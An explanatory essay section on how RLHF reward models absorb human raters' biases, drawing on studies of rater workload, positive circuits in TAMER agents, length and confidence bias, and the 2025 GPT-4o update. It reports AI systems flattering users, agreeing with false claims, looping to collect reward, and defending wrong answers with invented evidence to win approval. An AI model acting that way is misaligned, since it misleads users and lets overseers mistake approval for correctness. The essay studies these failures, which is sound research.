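Raters' accounts of their jobs give good reason to expect careless labels, even from people who aren't tired. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who worked on Google's Gemini models. About six months after she started, her time for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes.

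A survey of 160 US data workers suggests that such complaints are common. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, more than half of the workers given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These percentages may not hold for chatbot raters in general, because the survey also covers workers who do other kinds of data work and the union represents workers' interests.

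Insecure contracts can also lead to long shifts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer using the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that hires people to produce training data. Her first project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it soon afterwards. Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations, with an introductory call on a Sunday evening. Afraid that this work would disappear too, she kept going until she had to sleep. A company looking only at her labels would not know which ones she produced at the end of that night.

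Changing guidelines make fatigue even harder to detect in the labels. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes Google raters who faced tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. A rater who judges the same pair differently the second time may be correctly following new guidelines rather than tiring.

According to one estimate in The Nation (2025), Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, so one contractor's decision about deadlines could affect more than a thousand workers.

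Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who share prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. A model trained on their labels would then produce more such answers, especially for users in distress. The stress could come from the preference work itself, which may include prompts about abuse or self-harm, or from content moderation that the same workers do for the same vendor.

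They make five predictions and propose a plan for auditing public models, but they have not measured an effect. Most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers. The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences shift as they see more distressing content, but only companies hold the data for that. An unusually sympathetic model would not settle the question, since its developer may have wanted it that way.

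### Raters who hand the work to chatbots

Some raters deal with the workload by having a chatbot do it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for this. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted doing it, described needing "a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately takes anyone it catches off the project.

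Neither the contractors nor Mercor said how common this is, and catching contractors who use chatbots is difficult. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously quick work. The wording and punctuation can expose a contractor who pastes in a written critique, but not one who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice.

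A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

### When more labels help

The contractor's doubt is partly justified. Take a large number n of labels for similar pairs, and count each choice of answer a as 1 and each choice of answer b as 0. The average is

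average = p₀ + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Here p₀ is the share of choices that a would get from attentive raters under good conditions. Each e is the chance error in one label, and s is a shift that many raters share. If the chance errors are independent and centred on zero, they largely cancel out, leaving an error whose typical size is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 labels and 0.005 for 10,000. Buying more labels does not change s.

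Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the shift as s = f × δ, where f is the fraction of labels that raters produce under altered conditions and δ is the resulting change in the probability of choosing a. In one of their examples, the probability changes by 15 percentage points for a fifth of the labels, which moves the average by 3 points. The table compares a shift of that size with other faults that affect a fifth of the labels. The bracketed numbers are the reward differences, r(a) − r(b), that the Bradley-Terry formula would then assign.

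| What happens to one label in five | 80% of attentive raters prefer a | Attentive raters split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% choose a (1.39) | 50% choose a (0) |
| The rater clicks at random | 74% (1.05) | 50% (0) |
| The rater deliberately picks the worse answer | 68% (0.75) | 50% (0) |
| Shared conditions lower the chance of choosing a by 15 points | 77% (1.21) | 47% (−0.12) |

Random clicking and sabotage shrink the difference in scores between good and bad answers, but the good answer still scores higher. Only a shift that raters share creates a preference where attentive raters had none.

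When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the training labels for reward models, their accuracy at predicting human choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much more. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A company that checks only accuracy could therefore miss a good deal of careless labeling.

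Errors also do more harm on close pairs. Wu found that reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters waver most when they find one answer only slightly better, so real errors probably cluster on close pairs. But Wu's test was harsher than ordinary fatigue, because a tired rater who guesses still gets about half of those pairs right.

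Training the policy to maximise reward can amplify a reward difference as small as 0.12. With a penalty of weight β on the policy's drift from its starting point, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/β). That is a factor of about 11 when β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. Training usually stops well short of that optimum, so the actual effect would be smaller.

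Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of m, and the correlation between the errors of two people in a group is ρ, the number of raters has to be divided by

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

to get the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, and 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as an illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

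When raters waver between two similar answers, each rater's wavering may well be independent of the others'. But a deadline that pushes everyone towards whichever answer is quicker to check would shift their choices together. So would a habit of consulting the same chatbot, because its choices would then enter the data many times under different people's names.

### Did RLHF overlook an earlier finding?

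Cobot's satisfied users stopped giving feedback, but this problem did not carry over to RLHF annotation. Companies pay raters to answer every comparison, so even a contented or bored rater produces a label. The problem could return where companies train models on the reactions of ordinary users, who can stop responding whenever they like.

In 2001, Isbell and colleagues listed inconsistent rewards and drifting tastes among the difficulties of their project. The builders of RLHF also knew from their own work that judgments could be inconsistent, but they set the problem aside. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, and Ziegler and colleagues admitted that they found it hard to be consistent themselves. Stiennon and colleagues chose to cover more pairs instead of collecting several judgments of each. That is sensible if errors are independent, but checking whether they are requires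 repeat judgments and records of working conditions.

Interactive machine learning never showed that tired teachers judge worse, so RLHF's builders had no such finding about fatigue to ignore. They could have found one in research on crowdsourcing. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite papers from 2008 and 2012 reporting that annotators perform worse with long sessions and repetition. It is still unknown whether the same decline spoils preference data, but companies could find out by having raters repeat a few of the morning's comparisons at the end of the day.

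## Which biases of human judges do trained models pick up?

People who teach a machine tend to reward it more than they punish it. Thomaz and colleagues found that an average of 69.8% of the messages participants sent to Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot, were positive. Most participants gave more reward than punishment even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. This counted against the researchers' initial assumption that Sophie was earning more praise by getting better. Several participants said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on punishment because the robot showed no reaction to it.

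Knox and Stone found the same positive bias in the records of 46 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the car out of the valley. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, and their teachers still gave more reward than punishment.

### How praise keeps an agent from its goal

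This generosity can ruin the training of an agent that plans ahead, a problem Knox and Stone called "positive circuits". It arises in tasks where reaching the goal ends the attempt, so later rewards don't count towards that attempt.

An agent in such a task can head for the goal, collect some reward on the way, and stop. Or it can go round in a circle. If the teacher's key presses along the circle add up to slightly more reward than punishment, every lap increases the total. With an average reward of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of γ, circling forever is worth

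0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

The table compares this with a goal ten steps away, where the teacher gives the full reward of 1 for every step towards it.

| Discount factor γ | Value of circling forever | Value of going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 (Sophie's) | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent does better by circling, even though the teacher rewards progress twice as much as circling. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward for reaching the goal is large enough to make the agent stop circling.

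To test this, Knox and Stone took the reward models that 19 people had produced by teaching the Mountain Car agent. New agents learned from each model for 4,000 attempts at various discount factors, with a limit of 400 steps per attempt. At a discount factor of 1, the agents trained on all 19 models used up their 400 steps without reaching the goal, the worst possible result. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19 models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the failing agents, and all five were moving in loops.

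The 19 teachers had trained an agent that considered only the next reward, and they might have taught a more far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people recruited online taught a robot to cross a small grid. Each person's robot had one of five discount factors from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Some teachers tried to adapt, including one who noticed that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. But two-thirds still gave more reward than punishment, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop that the robot could repeat for a net gain in reward.

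Knox and Stone concluded that designers should fit the algorithm to the way people give reward, which in these tasks meant using a discount factor of zero. Two years later, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they reported another solution. If the agent treats the task as continuing after it reaches the goal, the goal no longer cuts off its reward, and in simple tasks a far-sighted agent can then learn well. They also distinguished the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, which the teacher cares about. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and still perform the task badly.

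RLHF researchers call a similar pattern over-optimisation of the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise a 2022 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model can worsen the policy's true performance. The cause is slightly different, because Gao's team studied a reward model that imperfectly represents what people want, whereas positive circuits can form even if the model predicts the teacher's key presses perfectly.

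### Why comparisons cancel generosity but not taste

Positive circuits are not a problem for language models trained in the usual way. The reward model gives one score to a whole response, so a generous rater does not pay the model again for every extra step. Comparisons also remove the generosity itself, since an amount c that raters add to both scores drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula:

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b)

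The amount c can even vary between raters and between prompts, because the two responses in a comparison share both.

The cancellation fails when raters' extra liking depends on something that one response has more of. Let q be the quality that the company wants to reward, f the amount of some other feature, such as length or flattery, and w the strength of raters' taste for it. Then

r(a) − r(b) = [q(a) − q(b)] + w × [f(a) − f(b)]

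Suppose b is better by 0.3, but a has one more unit of the feature and w is 0.5. The total is 0.2 in favour of a, so the formula predicts that raters will pick a, the worse response, 55% of the time.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences. Later researchers have looked for other such preferences.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

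Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a far larger reward model trained on the same data. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

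The team then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive reply agreeing with each. The reward model scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

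The crowdworkers in this experiment judged replies to somebody else, so they were not the ones being flattered. Some may not have known which reply was right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguish two reasons a rater might favour agreement. Agreement can seem kinder to the user, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but have not tested, that shared mistakes make the bias worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

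More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model should agree with users who are right. Their automatic grader therefore classifies whether the user's claim is valid before it rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied it to Bai's data and two other public datasets. One comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on replies from two models. The other, Community Alignment, comes from annotators in five countries.

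| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Part of this preference was reasonable. For valid factual claims, the gap in Bai's data was 14.5 points.

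The datasets differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreeing with the user does harm. On these, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Bai's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so their result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, but the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and judges. Even reasonable choices can teach a model to agree too readily because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns reward.

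### How training turns a weak taste into a strong one

Shapira and colleagues worked out that when a model is trained on such a preference, a small gap in score can multiply the odds of the favoured response, as it can with the shifts that shared working conditions could cause. The result also depends on how often the starting model already gave that response.

A biased reward does most damage where the starting model is unsure. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and endorsements score 0.1 higher than corrections. With a drift penalty of weight 0.05, ideal training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, so the trained model endorses the claim 65% of the time. If the starting model endorses it only 0.1% of the time, the same score gap raises that to 0.7%.

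One type of response can win more often than another and still get a lower reward on average. For example, if raters compare an endorsement with a correction in ten equally common pairings, and pick the endorsement 60% of the time in nine of them but only 1% of the time in the tenth, endorsements win 54% of all choices. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward, because a few answers that nearly everyone recognises as right can outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement.

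Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest.

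This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly praised work that the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. But when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward model cannot be its only source.

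Both teams suggest ways to correct the reward without new raters. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation, and the same reward model then selected less sycophantic replies. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting when a response endorses a false claim, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied.

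### Longer and more confident answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF on three sets of comparisons, and their answers got longer each time. One set, WebGPT, contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Training on it increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of machine-generated dialogue preferences and 53% on technical questions ranked by upvotes, where answers were already close to the length limit.

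Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with the real reward model. Any preference for long answers among the AI judges can't fully explain this, because the answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.

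The human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model amplified that preference. On WebGPT, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, although it predicted raters' choices only 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model seems to have learned little from these comparisons apart from length, so removing such a bias may also remove most of a model's ability to predict raters' choices.

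A confident tone, by contrast, affects whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, another marked their errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones.

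Assertiveness also correlated with the quality rating (0.68), though good answers may sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF passes this bias on to models is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

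### Do models become more convincing without becoming more correct?

If raters miss errors in some kinds of answer, training might produce more answers of that kind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

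Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The judges approved more of the models' output after RLHF, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The last two columns cover items the model got wrong both before and after training.

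| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | Wrong output accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

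The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. On the story questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence that the freelancers found more convincing than the starting model's.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this to faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model did not receive the story. They fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups (the first in the table), and also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49%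 to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment accuracy stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. But their objection changes the explanation, because a model that can't read the story, scored by a reward model that can't read it either, has little to improve except its argument. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a judge can't check an answer, but weak evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. Raters with too little time or knowledge may sometimes be in a similar position. The objection affects the programming result less, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there.

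### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained on users' approval and was noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

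OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and described the training in more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to memory and the use of newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

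Giving a thumbs-up is more like pressing TAMER's approval key than comparing replies, because someone using the system judges a single reply. Users who were generous to every reply would still have done no harm, since they would have raised all the scores equally. The danger was that users might press the button more readily after an agreeable reply, and OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour such replies. But it called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the change came from the thumbs data alone.

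The same taste probably helped the update pass its tests. Before the release, OpenAI offered the new version to a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and how much people used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Approval was part of both the reward and the check on the result, so the check was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval.

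Some of the sycophancy in a released model comes from sources other than its reward. OpenAI saw users' stored memories make it worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about seven percentage points, with no further training.

### How much did the early studies predict?

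Knox and Stone's papers had shown by 2017 that a reward model learns people's habits as judges along with what they want, and that an agent can earn more predicted approval while doing worse at its task. The GPT-4o update fits that description fairly well, as do the reward models that turned a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one.

The same reader would have had no particular reason to look for flattery. The car and the Tetris player could not talk to their teachers, so they could not win them over with compliments or a confident tone. In Sophie's Kitchen, people gave the machine generous feedback, but the earlier experiments on this positive bias did not test whether a machine would flatter people, as the language-model studies do.

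Knox and Stone's main remedy, maximising only the teacher's immediate reward, would not have helped either, because it relies on a teacher who thinks ahead. ChatGPT's users did not have to think ahead when they pressed a button, and OpenAI itself concluded that it had given immediate reactions too much weight. But the principle behind the remedy, that designers should adapt the algorithm to how people actually give feedback, applies equally to a penalty on agreement.

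Positive bias did not carry over to RLHF because comparisons cancel it, although Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for a different reason. The wider finding, that models learn and amplify their judges' biases, comes closer to a rediscovery. Sharma and Wen, with their colleagues, reported it in language models without citing Isbell or Knox. RLHF pipelines had partly addressed the danger since 2019 by penalising models for drifting too far from their starting point as training raised their scores. That penalty limits how far training can amplify a bias, but the bias stays in the reward model.

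## Do people judge against a fixed standard or against the model's current behaviour?

A rater's preference for long or agreeable answers can stay the same throughout training, but researchers in interactive machine learning also found judgments that change because the learner changes. A teacher may praise a beginner for a clumsy action and scold an expert for the same one. Such feedback is called policy-dependent because the teacher compares the action with the learner's current policy rather than with a fixed standard.

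MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with marks for scolding, a mild shock, praise and treats.

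The slider had no effect because the researchers had scripted all three of the dog's walks. On the first two, the dog behaved as badly or as well as the participant had been told to expect. On the third, every dog took the detour, so everyone judged the same first step. Its average rating was 9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched an alright dog, and −10.8 from those who had watched a good dog. Only the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically reliable.

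Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's users did, but tired or bored teachers would do the same. Fatigue is a poor explanation for why one group rewarded a step that another group punished after the same number of walks.

### Feedback as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

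A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the learner's average behaviour in that situation.

Suppose a learner can choose between actions worth 4, 6 and 9. The table gives the advantage of each as the learner improves.

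| What the learner now does | V | Action worth 4 | Action worth 6 | Action worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action worth 4 | 4 | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Always takes the action worth 6 | 6 | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Always takes the action worth 9 | 9 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

An action worth 6 gets +2 while the learner averages 4, and nothing once the learner averages 6. MacGlashan and colleagues call this fading of praise "diminishing returns", and it means the teacher doesn't have to reward a habit forever. The same action gets −3 once the learner has found something better. In this strategy, which they call "policy shaping", the teacher rewards a mediocre action while it is still progress and punishes it later. The top row also illustrates "differential feedback", in which a big improvement gets more reward than a small one.

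The dog experiment supports this account only in part. For people who had already seen the dog take two detours, a third was its usual behaviour and so had zero advantage, yet they gave it the lowest average score of all. They were probably judging the dog partly by its earlier walks and partly by the shortest route, which they knew they were supposed to teach.

### How COACH and TAMER treat the same praise

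The COACH algorithm takes feedback to be an advantage. It adapts a standard design, the actor-critic algorithm, in which one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH has no critic because the teacher does that job. After each signal, it adjusts the policy by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here, θ denotes the policy's adjustable numbers, f the teacher's feedback, and α the step size. The term ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, the updates lead to a policy that no small change would improve.

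TAMER assumes that feedback is independent of the policy. It treats each signal as an example of the number its model should predict, so weak praise after strong praise lowers the model's prediction for that action. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot, which had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with many rapid rewards, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, which lowered the prediction for staying, and the robot drove forward.

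Suppose the rapid rewards had taught TAMER to predict a reward of 5 for staying, and it predicted 3 for driving. A reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction towards 1, and once it falls below 3, the robot prefers to drive. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

COACH learned five behaviours on this robot in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed to learn the two that the trainer built up from parts. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that an algorithm can use such feedback than that ordinary people would give it.

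### Reward as a message

Two studies of dog training by an overlapping team examined what people mean by a reward. A teacher could intend it as an incentive, expecting the dog to seek more treats, or as a message that the dog has just done the right thing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, distinguished the two by looking for positive circuits, loops in which a learner can collect praise forever. A teacher who intends rewards as incentives should avoid creating these loops, but 36 of 39 participants created at least one.

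In another experiment in the same paper, 180 people trained virtual dogs that actually learned, each controlled by one of six algorithms. Some algorithms treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and people taught these dogs to walk along a path and into a house. The other algorithms maximised reward, and their dogs learned to stay on the path but often kept walking about on it, collecting praise, instead of entering the house. The people teaching the reward-maximising dogs did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did.

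When people train a learner that is improving, their rewards seem to fall between a fixed standard and a pure advantage, which compares an action with the learner's current behaviour. Under a fixed standard, rewards for correct steps would stay constant as the learner improved, while under a pure advantage they would fall to zero. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train a dog scripted to improve over several days. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, and their rewards for correct steps shrank but stayed positive. In a longer version in the 2019 paper, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row, and rewards for its correct steps were still about 0.4 at the end, on a scale where "Good dog!" was 0.5 and treats were 1.

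Teachers adjust their feedback to the learner's progress, but they also keep confirming correct behaviour. An algorithm that assumes they do only one of these will misread some of their feedback.

### Why fresh comparisons help

RLHF also trains a model that changes while people judge it, and comparisons collected early can become outdated for two reasons. The reward model may have to score outputs unlike any it was trained on, or the raters may change their standard. The two problems are easy to confuse because new comparisons would help with either, but only the change in raters' standards is a finding of interactive machine learning.

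Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that training can go wrong when an agent produces behaviour unfamiliar to the reward model. In one experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. On the Atari game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned from the early clips only part of what makes for good play. As the agent changed, it reached situations those clips did not cover, and it maximised the part the reward model had learned.

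Software supplied the labels in this experiment by checking which clip had the higher true reward, so no rater's standard could have shifted. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback needs to be "intertwined" with learning. In their normal runs, they collected comparisons throughout training and halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled, to balance getting a good start against keeping up with the agent.

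Language-model teams reached a similar practice with larger batches. Anthropic retrained weekly, and Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using its latest chat models so that the reward model would stay accurate on their outputs. Textbook accounts now treat the choice as basic. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, divides RLHF into an offline form that uses a fixed set of comparisons and an online form that adds more during training.

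Newer data is not always better, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO used either existing answers from a public dataset or on-policy data, meaning judgments of answers that the current model had just written. The scores below are win rates against reference answers on a standard test, adjusted for length.

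| Model | Before training | After existing answers | After its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr, after one round on existing answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on existing ones. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own answers as from existing ones, but after a round of training on existing answers, it also did better with its own. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied answers, and its own lack variety. Later it needs high-quality answers, which by then it can write itself.

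This experiment also doesn't show whether raters change, because the same model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of data. Engineers tend to treat the choice of data source as a matter of tuning. For *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), researchers tried six combinations of data source and preliminary training so that they could test each algorithm under its best conditions.

### Does a moving standard affect comparisons?

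Suppose raters do judge language models as people judged the dog, by how much an answer improves on the model's usual standard. For two responses a and b to the same prompt x, the difference between their advantages is

[Q(x, a) − V(x)] − [Q(x, b) − V(x)] = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b)

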